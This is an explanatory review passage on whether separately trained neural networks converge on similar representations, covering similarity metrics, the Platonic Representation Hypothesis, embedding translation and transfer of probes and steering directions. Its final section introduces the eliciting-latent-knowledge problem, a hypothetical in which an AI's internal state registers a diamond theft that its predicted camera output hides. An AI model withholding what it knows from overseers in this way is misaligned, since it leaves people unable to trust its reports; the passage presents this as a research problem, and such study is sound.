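A Pizza network is therefore less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. In one network with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. Between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more important, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention.

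Both algorithms start from the same circles, so comparing only the number vectors would miss how they differ. The networks then combine those vectors differently and keep different information. A Clock network's combined point depends only on the sum, which is the minimal sufficient statistic for the answer. A Pizza network's midpoint also depends on the difference between a and b, which the answer doesn't require. Trained networks also find other solutions. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular number vectors. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail.

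In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

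In their account, each first-layer neuron's response to its inputs follows a wave of a single frequency. If the clock has 66 hours and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats every six hours, so the neuron can pick out all the numbers with a particular remainder after division by 6. If the clock has 67 hours, the wave's period is not a whole number of hours, so the neuron picks out numbers with approximately the right position in the cycle. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and only the correct sum fits all of them.

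This takes surprisingly few frequencies. Suppose the network adds up m waves with randomly chosen frequencies, each of which peaks at 1 for the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer's score exceeds all others by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the number of hours. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for 59 hours, and nine for 5,900.

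To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted waves and the later-layer neurons with sums of waves, many of the networks stayed just as accurate. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as the theorem suggests. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors were an exception, using every possible frequency, about n/2. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or learned vectors reduces the number of frequencies so sharply.

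Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, because it uses a looser definition of "the same algorithm". They compare it to a search method that one programmer implements with a list and another with a queue. The shared template also doesn't fix the frequencies, which affect the geometry. Over all 59 numbers, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no linear map turns a circle with frequency 3 into one with frequency 17. McCracken and colleagues make such neurons look alike by renumbering the inputs, but the maps on the ladder of equivalence change only the representation. The two circles still contain the same information, because each gives every number its own position.

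## Do separately trained networks grow more alike as they improve?

Nobody can calculate the best possible representation of photographs or English text, so researchers compare trained networks with one another. They often find that better networks are more alike in which inputs they place close together. The exact distances between inputs match much less closely. Part of the early evidence for convergence came from similarity scores that rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

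### Two similarity scores

To compare two networks, we give both the same inputs and record one vector per input from each. The two networks' vectors may have different numbers of coordinates, and those coordinates have no common meaning, so most similarity scores compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each network's average vector from all of its vectors. Let K_ij be the dot product of the resulting vectors for inputs i and j in one network, and L_ij the same dot product in the other. In its simplest, linear form, the score is

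CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if one network's table of dot products is a multiple of the other's. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling a representation does not affect CKA, but other linear maps do. If we weight the eight coin sequences equally, the number of heads and the predicted probability have a CKA of 1, because they differ only by a shift and a change of scale. The three flips and their running totals score only 0.68, although a linear map turns either one into the other. The three flips and the number of heads score 0.58.

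Nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) uses only the list of each input's closest neighbors. If N(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in one network, and N′(i) is the corresponding set in the other, the score is

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

where the sum runs over all inputs and the vertical bars count the neighbors that both sets contain. If we measure closeness by distance, this score ignores everything that CKA ignores. It also ignores any other map that leaves the neighbor lists intact, however much the map changes the distances. Some studies measure closeness by the angle between vectors instead, and then a shift can change the score.

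An invertible linear map can change either score. The network with the stretched axis gives the same probabilities as the original network, but CKA between the two is 0.49 and mKNN with k = 1 is 2/3. A low score therefore doesn't show that two networks predict differently or contain different information.

A hybrid called CKNNA uses the same products as CKA but counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both networks, so it is low when the neighbor lists have little in common.

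### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2015, long before the current debate, Yixuan Li and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting weights often develop similar features. Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that larger image classifiers resembled one another more than smaller ones did.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) generalizes from such findings. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. Photos and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them is supposed to recover the structure of whatever produced them.

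They first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and data sets, using neighbor overlap on photos of places. They grouped the models by how well each performed on a separate set of visual tasks. The models in the strongest group had similar representations, while those in the weaker groups varied more.

The more surprising test compared vision models with language models trained without images. Huh and colleagues gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. Two models agree about a pair of pictures if the pictures are neighbors in the vision model's representation and their captions are neighbors in the language model's. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with one of the vision models, DINOv2, also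 did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest overlap was only 0.16. With ten neighbors per input, the two models shared 1.6 neighbors on average, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Some of the gap should exist even if the hypothesis is true, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and a picture can hardly express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech." In their mathematical argument for convergence, Huh and colleagues assume that every kind of observation contains all the information about the underlying event. They suggest that in more realistic cases, the information two modalities share limits how similar their representations can become. To test this, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions to various lengths. The more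 detailed the caption, the better the language models' representations matched the vision models'.

### When unrelated networks look alike

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score unrelated networks would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for CKA this chance level depends on the networks' width (the number of units in a layer).

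Suppose two networks have d units each, and all their activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is zero, but in a sample of n inputs it typically comes out around 1/√n, positive or negative. Apart from a constant factor, the numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of these covariances. There are d² pairs of units, so the sum is about d²/n. The denominator compares each network with itself. Each of its d units has a covariance of about 1 with itself, and the chance covariances between different units add roughly another d²/n. The expected score is therefore about

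(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.5 if each had 1,024 units and about 0.8 if each had 4,096. Activations in real networks vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers this chance score, but it still grows with the number of units.

The neighbor overlap expected by chance does not depend on network width. In an unrelated network, an input's k nearest neighbors are a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs.

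Depth can inflate both scores. Nobody knows which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 768 would be about three standard deviations above the average. In practice, neighboring layers have similar scores, which reduces this effect, but deeper models are still more likely to produce a high score by chance. They also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width combine.

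Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairing. They match each picture with a randomly chosen caption, which removes any real relation between the two networks but leaves their width and depth unchanged. They then search all the layer pairs again for the best score, and repeat the procedure many times. Let τ be the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

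(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and negative results count as zero. If the best CKA is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20.

In tests on random numbers, uncalibrated CKA rose with width and depth, while the calibrated score stayed near zero. The calibrated score still detected a real relation when the signal was strong enough. Calibrating each pair of layers separately was not enough, because choosing the best pair afterward inflates the result.

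### The Aristotelian alternative

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 1,024 image-text pairs. They compared three families of language models with five families of vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA could differ greatly between models. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability.

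| Score | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Which inputs are neighbors | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities between shared neighbors | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

The correlation fell by about half for scores that compare the whole geometry and hardly changed for those based on neighbors. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared language models with large enough models trained on video.

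Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby inputs, and after calibration it showed no alignment. So the models placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. They propose that networks converge on shared neighborhood relations, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations in the *Categories*. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks can share neighbors without sharing a geometry.

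This result removes much of the evidence for global convergence but doesn't disprove it. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and Gröger and colleagues say they can report only whether evidence for convergence remains after calibration. The global trend may have been small from the start. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues themselves described it as very weak under CKA. A very weak trend can still have a correlation of 0.86, because a score can rise steadily with ability but only by a small amount.

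### Neighbors, connections and distances

Neighbor overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA considers all inputs and depends on the numerical similarities between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks whether convergence is really limited to local structure or whether it is limited to structure that doesn't depend on exact distances.

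To find out, they needed a global score that ignores distances, so they compared the two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that appear in both trees, regardless of their length.

On the same kind of data, the trees overlapped more than expected by chance in all 204 pairs of vision and language models. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbor overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

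You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. That is probably right, but the two scores are not independent. The tree always includes the links between nearest neighbors, and these make up at least half of its links, so some of the agreement between the trees is local agreement measured in another way.

They then tested distances by giving each shared link a weight. After bringing the two networks to a common scale, they calculated

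weight = exp(−|log(a/b)| / t)

where a and b are the lengths of the link in the two networks, and t sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths are equal, the weight is 1. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10 percent longer in one network than in the other, and the average share of the original scores that remained.

| Tolerance t | Weight at a 10 percent difference | Neighbor overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
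|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test becomes stricter, so the decline alone isn't very informative. More importantly, stricter tests also weakened the link between similarity and model size, for both neighbors and trees. Larger models agreed more on which inputs to connect, but there was weaker evidence that they agreed more on the lengths of the connections.

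Local and global scores diverged clearly only under still stricter tests. With t = 0.001, neighbor overlap was above chance for all 204 model pairs and tree overlap for 85.3 percent of them. With t = 0.0001, the shares fell to 89.7 and 40.2 percent. You et al. found a similar pattern with video and text, and also with a different distance measure that accounts for the data's local shape.

Distances may differ fairly mildly between networks. The neighbor scores in the table are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15 to 20 percent on average. But distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar to one another anyway, so this small difference is weaker evidence that the networks are alike than it would otherwise be.

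### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why neighbors might match when distances don't. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents an input roughly as a weighted sum of vectors for the input's attributes. A photo of a red bicycle in the rain might be the sum of a "red" vector, a "bicycle" vector and a "rain" vector. In their model, an input has the same attributes in every network, but networks differ in the direction they use for each attribute, how heavily they weight it, and the random errors they have from limited training data.

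The dot product between two inputs is then mostly a weighted count of the attributes they share. It also contains a noise term and an error term, which arises because the attribute vectors aren't exactly at right angles. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if both terms are small, two inputs are close whenever they share enough attributes. All good networks would therefore give each input nearly the same neighbors, though the distances could still differ if the networks weight the attributes differently.

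They tested this on 30 representations from 24 language, image and text-embedding models, some of which handle both images and text. For each representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 32 to 128 features out of 16,384. On captioned photos, neighbor overlap was usually higher for these sparse features than for the original vectors, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Most exceptions were pairs of models of the same modality.

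This fits their explanation, but the autoencoders could also have helped by removing noise. Bangachev and colleagues discarded features that responded to more than 10 percent of the inputs, which may have removed quirks of individual models along with features that were hard to interpret. They also made every pair of models more similar with a simpler correction, which subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the results to the same length.

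Another experiment used single English words to measure the effect of training data. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on the neighbors of common words than on those of rare ones. The overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency in ordinary English. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so we would expect this if networks estimate a common structure from limited data. The pattern persisted when the researchers compared only adjectives, only verbs or only nouns, and when they used only words that every model treats as a single token. The models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models.

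The explanation also suggests that calibration may not settle how width affects CKA scores. In a wider layer, the vectors for different attributes can be closer to right angles, which reduces the error term. Bangachev and colleagues found that the dictionaries of wider models had this property. So wider networks may score higher on CKA partly by chance and partly because they represent the shared attributes with less interference.

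### Molecules, materials and proteins

Networks in chemistry often work from very different descriptions of the same molecule. Some take a string of letters, while others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including general language models that received chemical formulas as text.

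They mostly used CKNNA with 25 neighbors and up to 50,000 structures from each data set. With so few neighbors among so many structures, chance similarity is negligible. They also compared only the last hidden layer of each model, so they did not search for the best pair of layers. The two problems that Gröger and colleagues identified therefore have little effect on these comparisons.

Models that took the same kind of input were strongly aligned. Models that read strings were less aligned with models that used atomic positions, but Edamadaka and colleagues report that these pairs still scored higher than the best pairs of vision and language models. The two comparisons used different data and different numbers of neighbors, so they are only loosely comparable. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were almost twice as similar as the best pairs of string and position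 models for small molecules. Shi and colleagues caution that some of this similarity may come from evolution, since related proteins have similar sequences and similar structures. They suggest measuring this effect by comparing each model with a simple representation based only on sequence similarity.

Many of the models were interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. The smaller a model's error in predicting energies, the more similar it was to the best model. This held for 1,000 inorganic materials, where the best model had 1.4 billion parameters, and for 1,000 small molecules, where a different model was best. For the molecules, Edamadaka and colleagues measured similarity with a global score based on all the distances between structures.

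One family of models, MACE-OFF, was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but was not very similar to the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it had specialized, and note that the model that most others resembled did better on a broader set of molecules.

Training data affected the representations more than architecture did when the inputs resembled that data. For example, two models with different architectures trained on the same materials were more alike than two with the same architecture trained on different materials. But on large, unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture were most alike.

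On those unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models performed poorly, yet by one measure they contained nearly the same information. They seem to have missed the same features. Networks can therefore be similar because they all fail or because they all succeed, and we need to test their performance separately to tell which.

Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh of Imperial College London reached a similar conclusion about interatomic potentials by another method. Kakar, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, reports that they compared seven leading potentials in 2026. They described each atom's surroundings by their similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, or "anchors", which gave all seven models a common set of coordinates. In these coordinates, the models organized the chemical elements in much the same way and reflected the regularities of the periodic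 table.

However, Shi and colleagues find that the two studies report conflicting results about interatomic potentials. They suggest this may be because Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared the neighbors of single atoms. Other possible reasons they list are differences in the data and the use of 100 anchors, which may have changed which atoms were neighbors. Finding out which difference matters would require applying both methods to the same samples.

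### World models

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, become more alike when they learn the same environment. Each model combined a fixed image encoder with a six-layer predictor trained to predict the encoder's next output. The encoders came from earlier projects and had been trained in different ways. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers, while ResNet is a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across an image.

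The researchers trained a predictor for each encoder in five simulated environments. They chose the predictor for the smallest DINOv2 model after ten passes through the training data as the reference, because it planned most reliably. They then measured how much the neighbors in the other predictors overlapped with those in the reference. The table shows how often the models reached their goal in three of the environments.

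| Image encoder | Maze | Pushing a block | Passing a wall | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 100% | 90% | 90% | (reference) |
| DINOv2, largest | 74% | 88% | 92% | High from the start |
| SigLIP | 100% | 68% | 86% | Rose in most environments |
| MAE | 88% | 72% | 56% | Rose in most environments |
| ResNet | 76% | 26% | 30% | Stayed low |

Similar encoders don't fully explain the rise for SigLIP and MAE. Li and colleagues compared the encoders' outputs directly and found some overlap, but it usually fell after the first pass of predictor training, then often rose again by the tenth. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more similar to their own encoders. This suggests that learning to predict the environment produced a new similarity.

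ResNet's low overlap could mean either that weaker models are less alike or that architecture matters. The maze results favor the second. ResNet succeeded in the maze slightly more often than three of the four DINOv2 models, but its overlap with the reference was still the lowest. The same broad division between transformers and ResNet appeared with SigLIP or MAE as the reference.

More training did not lead to steady convergence. With up to 50 passes through the data, the overlap sometimes rose, fell or leveled off, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. So the evidence supports partial convergence among models with related encoders, in one type of world model and simple environments.

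### Reality, data or correlation?

The strongest interpretation of these results is that networks become alike because they are all discovering the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successful theories get closer to the truth.

Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores cannot support this conclusion, because similar encodings do not determine what either network represents. If bad light makes a horse look like a dog to both networks, both will place the horse among the dogs, and their similarity score will rise. They think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. Their objection also applies to the Aristotelian hypothesis if we read that hypothesis as a claim about reality, since shared neighbor lists are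 also only correlations.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained networks share a common structure but reject the Platonic explanation of it. The structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People wrote the texts and took the photos the networks learned from, and chose what to describe and photograph. Huh and colleagues mention a related bias among researchers, who often try to build systems that reason like people. This could make those systems converge even if other forms of intelligence are possible.

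Comparisons with people don't settle the matter. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which humans, a language model and a model that also processes images picked the odd one out from several objects. The study collected 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects, and the models' judgments implied much the same structure as the human judgments. But we would expect this whether the models had learned about the objects themselves or about how people talk about them. The similarities between models and brain activity can also be slight. In another study they describe, the similarities between words in two language models correlated at only 0.06 and 0.09 with the similarities in recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories.

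To tell whether networks agree because they model the same reality or because they learned from similar data, we would need networks that learned about the same things from independent sources. The models of materials come closer to this than language models do, because most of them learned from physical calculations rather than from human descriptions. But most of the interatomic potentials were trained on calculations that use variants of one approximation, PBE, so they could also agree because they learned the same errors. MACE-OFF, the accurate model that was unlike the others, learned from a different approximation, but it also trained on different molecules, so we can't tell which of the two made it different.

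Landau and Keren suggest looking at how a network uses its representations, since what a state represents may depend on what later parts of the network do with it. A similarity score does not measure this. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that it also does not identify which features two networks share. They distinguish between being able to convert one network's vectors into another's and finding the same individual concepts in both. In their experiments, training for one did not reliably produce the other.

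## Can one model's representation be translated into another's?

A similarity score measures how alike two representations are, but not whether one could replace the other. Researchers can test this by translating one network's vectors into another's coordinates and checking whether they work in place of that network's own vectors. Such translations often succeed, sometimes without any examples of which vectors correspond. A translation between an AI's concepts and human ones could also help people find out what the AI has learned.

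### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. A small trained layer between them, the stitch, converts the sender's vectors into inputs for the receiver. If the combined network is about as accurate as the original receiver, the sender's representation contains what the receiver's later layers need. The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. According to Klabunde and colleagues, researchers have stitched transformers with a linear map applied to each token separately.

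Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reviews later work, which found that networks trained on the same task in different ways usually lose little accuracy when stitched together. This seemed to suggest that all successful networks learn similar representations.

The coin predictors show why that conclusion is too strong. Suppose the sender is the count predictor and the receiver is the sequence predictor, whose readout is 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.2. A stitch that turns the count k into (k/3, k/3, k/3) gives exactly the right probability every time, because the readout depends only on the sum of its inputs. But the stitch doesn't recover the order of the flips, which the receiver's representation normally contains.

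An alternative, direct matching, trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own vectors instead of the right answers. In the coin example, the best linear stitch is the same as before, but it now scores poorly because it recovers only 56 percent of the variation in the three flips. Direct matching therefore detects the missing information, but it also penalizes differences that don't affect the output.

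Stitches trained on the task can succeed in unexpected cases. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of small image networks to much earlier layers of others and still got high accuracy. They suspect that such stitches produce vectors that differ from the ones the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. If each class has its own cluster of noise, the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label.

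Two networks can also be stitched together successfully even if they rely on different features of the input. For example, one might recognize cows by their shape and the other by the grass around them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes this problem to stitching only testing what happens after the joint, not which differences between inputs each network ignored before it.

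*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that if two representations have similar tables of similarities between inputs, stitching can add only a limited amount of error. Stitching can also work when the tables differ, so it is less safe to infer similar geometry from successful stitching than the reverse.

### Shared landmarks

Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to compare networks without training a stitch. Their relative representations, which Dar (2025) describes in *mini-vec2vec*, locate each input by its similarity to a set of anchor examples, as Li and Walsh did with the surroundings of atoms. If E(z) is a network's vector for the input z, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the new coordinates are

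r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(a_k))]

where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For example, suppose a network places two anchors at right angles and an input 30 degrees from the first. The input's relative coordinates are 0.87 and 0.50. A second network that rotates all these vectors gives the same coordinates, so a readout trained on one network's coordinates also works on the other's.

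If the second network instead stretches the first anchor's axis tenfold, the coordinates become 1.00 and 0.06. This stretch need not change the network's predictions, so two networks can make the same predictions but have different relative representations. The method works to the extent that training produces similar angles in the two networks. Both must also process the same anchors.

### Translation without shared examples

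Translation is sometimes possible even without anchors. Suppose two networks each sort texts into three topics, and the distances between the topics are 3, 4 and 5 in both. Only one of the six ways to pair up the topics preserves these distances, so we can tell which topics correspond without knowing what any of the texts say. If all three distances were equal, all six pairings would preserve them, and we couldn't tell which one was right.

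Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* to translate between text embedding models, which give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. They conjecture that models trained with the same objective on the same type of data become so alike that a translation between them can always be learned without matched examples. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

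Their system, vec2vec, sends both models' vectors into a common space and from there into either model's own space. It has no correct translations to learn from, so it trains on indirect requirements:

- Another network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to its starting point.
- A vector that passes through the common space and back into its own should stay the same.
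- The similarities between vectors should survive translation.

The researchers trained vec2vec on a million short passages per model, with no passages shared between the two models in a pair. They then translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether the nearest vector in the target model belonged to the same text. Three of the five main models were built from the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors match almost perfectly without any translation, so the 14 pairings of models with different origins are a better test of translation. The table gives the range of results for these pairings and for ten with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text.

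| Test | Candidates | Right text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the training source | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92 percent with a million vectors from the source model, 81 percent with 50,000, and 1 percent with 10,000.

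Training was unstable too, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. Across all runs, an average of 41 percent of the candidates were closer to the translated vector than the correct one was, while random guessing would give 50 percent.

The instability seems to come from vec2vec's training method rather than from a lack of shared structure, because Dar got better results with a simpler method. Dar's method sorts each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models so that the similarities among one model's clusters match those among the other's as closely as possible. It uses the paired clusters to roughly match individual texts, calculates a rotation from those matches, and refines it. With 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary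 processor, the method ranked the right text first 96 to 100 percent of the time.

The final map is linear and close to a rotation, so these models share much of their geometry. This agreement is less surprising than it would be in the hidden layers of a language model, because people use embedding models by comparing the similarities between their vectors, and developers train the models to get those similarities right. The match is also far from exact. After Dar subtracted each model's average vector, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the correct ones. That is enough to pick out one text among thousands because the vectors for the wrong texts are even further away.

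Images and text are harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues aligned 21 pairs of vision and language models without using information about which caption belonged to which photo. On average, 15 percent of the candidate matches were closer than the correct one, compared with 0.06 percent for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. The alignment captured the type of scene and broad categories of objects but usually not the specific image. It still worked for most pairs of models when the photos and captions came from different collections, although the average rose to 24 percent.

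This evidence bears on the dispute about whether networks share only local neighborhoods. A wide layer can raise a CKA score by chance, but it can't make a translation work on new inputs. Schnaus and colleagues also found that large clusters matched more consistently than close neighbors did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that agreement is mainly local. But they did not test whether this shared structure grows as models improve.

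### From one brain to another

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied Dar's method to people. They used fMRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow, from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photos, most of them several times. For each person, they trained a separate encoder that turned activity at about 85,000 points in the brain into a vector of 128 numbers. The encoder learned to produce similar vectors for repeated viewings of the same photo and different vectors for different photos, without using data from other people or from AI models.

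The researchers then looked for rotations between each person's vectors and every other person's, using only photos that no two people had both seen. Because the results depended on the random starting point, they calculated ten candidate rotations for each pair of people. They kept the combination that was most consistent across people, so that rotating from person A to B and then to C gave nearly the same result as rotating directly from A to C. They tested the rotations on 515 other photos that all eight people had seen.

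| Method | Average rank of the right photo | Right photo ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 258 | 0.2% |
| Scans compared without alignment | 189 | 0.7% |
| Rotation without shared photos | 2.7 | 78% |
| One common space for all eight people | 2.1 | 82% |
| Rotation fitted to shared photos | 1.7 | 88% |

When Schnaus and colleagues selected among candidate rotations, about 0.3 percent of the candidate photos ranked ahead of the right one, compared with about 3.5 percent when they averaged over runs. The selection did not use the correct answers, but it required data from several people.

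Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have contributed to the match. Human brains also have similar anatomy and development, so the result is better evidence about people than about good predictors in general. AI models matched brains less closely. Even when learned from matched photos, the best rotation from a vision model to a person's brain vectors ranked the right photo first only 29 percent of the time. More flexible linear maps raised this to 51 percent.

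### Moving probes and steering directions

Many applications only require translating particular directions, not a whole representation. A probe is a direction w whose dot product with a network's activations h indicates whether some concept is present, such as the truth of a statement. Researchers add a steering direction to the activations to change the model's behavior.

Steering directions and probes require different translations. If a matrix M converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering direction d from A becomes Md in B. To use A's probe w on an activation h from B, we need a matrix N that converts B's activations into A's. The probe's score is then w·(Nh), which equals (Nᵀw)·h, so the translated probe is Nᵀw.

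Most early transfers stayed within one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two small Pythia models, and between two Gemma models it moved directions that change the language of a response. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used small models to steer larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with directions from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, using a map calculated from the models' label vectors alone.

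In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on neutral text, then used them to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Translated steering directions had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

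In *VERS* (2026), steering transferred more easily than reading. Steering with a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reduced expressions of doubt in the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, the largest with 235 billion. The same project trained a tool to describe the small model's activations in words and rebuild them from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 63 percent of the variation in the small model but only 33 to 39 percent in two larger ones. This doesn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker, because describing an entire internal state is a much harder test than detecting one concept.

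Models seem to represent "I can't answer this" in corresponding ways even though they differ in which questions they can answer. Sadeghi and Becker also trained probes to detect whether a model would fail to answer a factual question correctly in six attempts. These probes kept 89 to 96 percent of their above-chance performance in other models. Yet the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer, scoring 0.56 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

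### What convergence would mean for alignment

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the picture looks normal. The AI's internal state might register the theft even though its predicted video looks normal, and the problem is to get the AI to report the theft.

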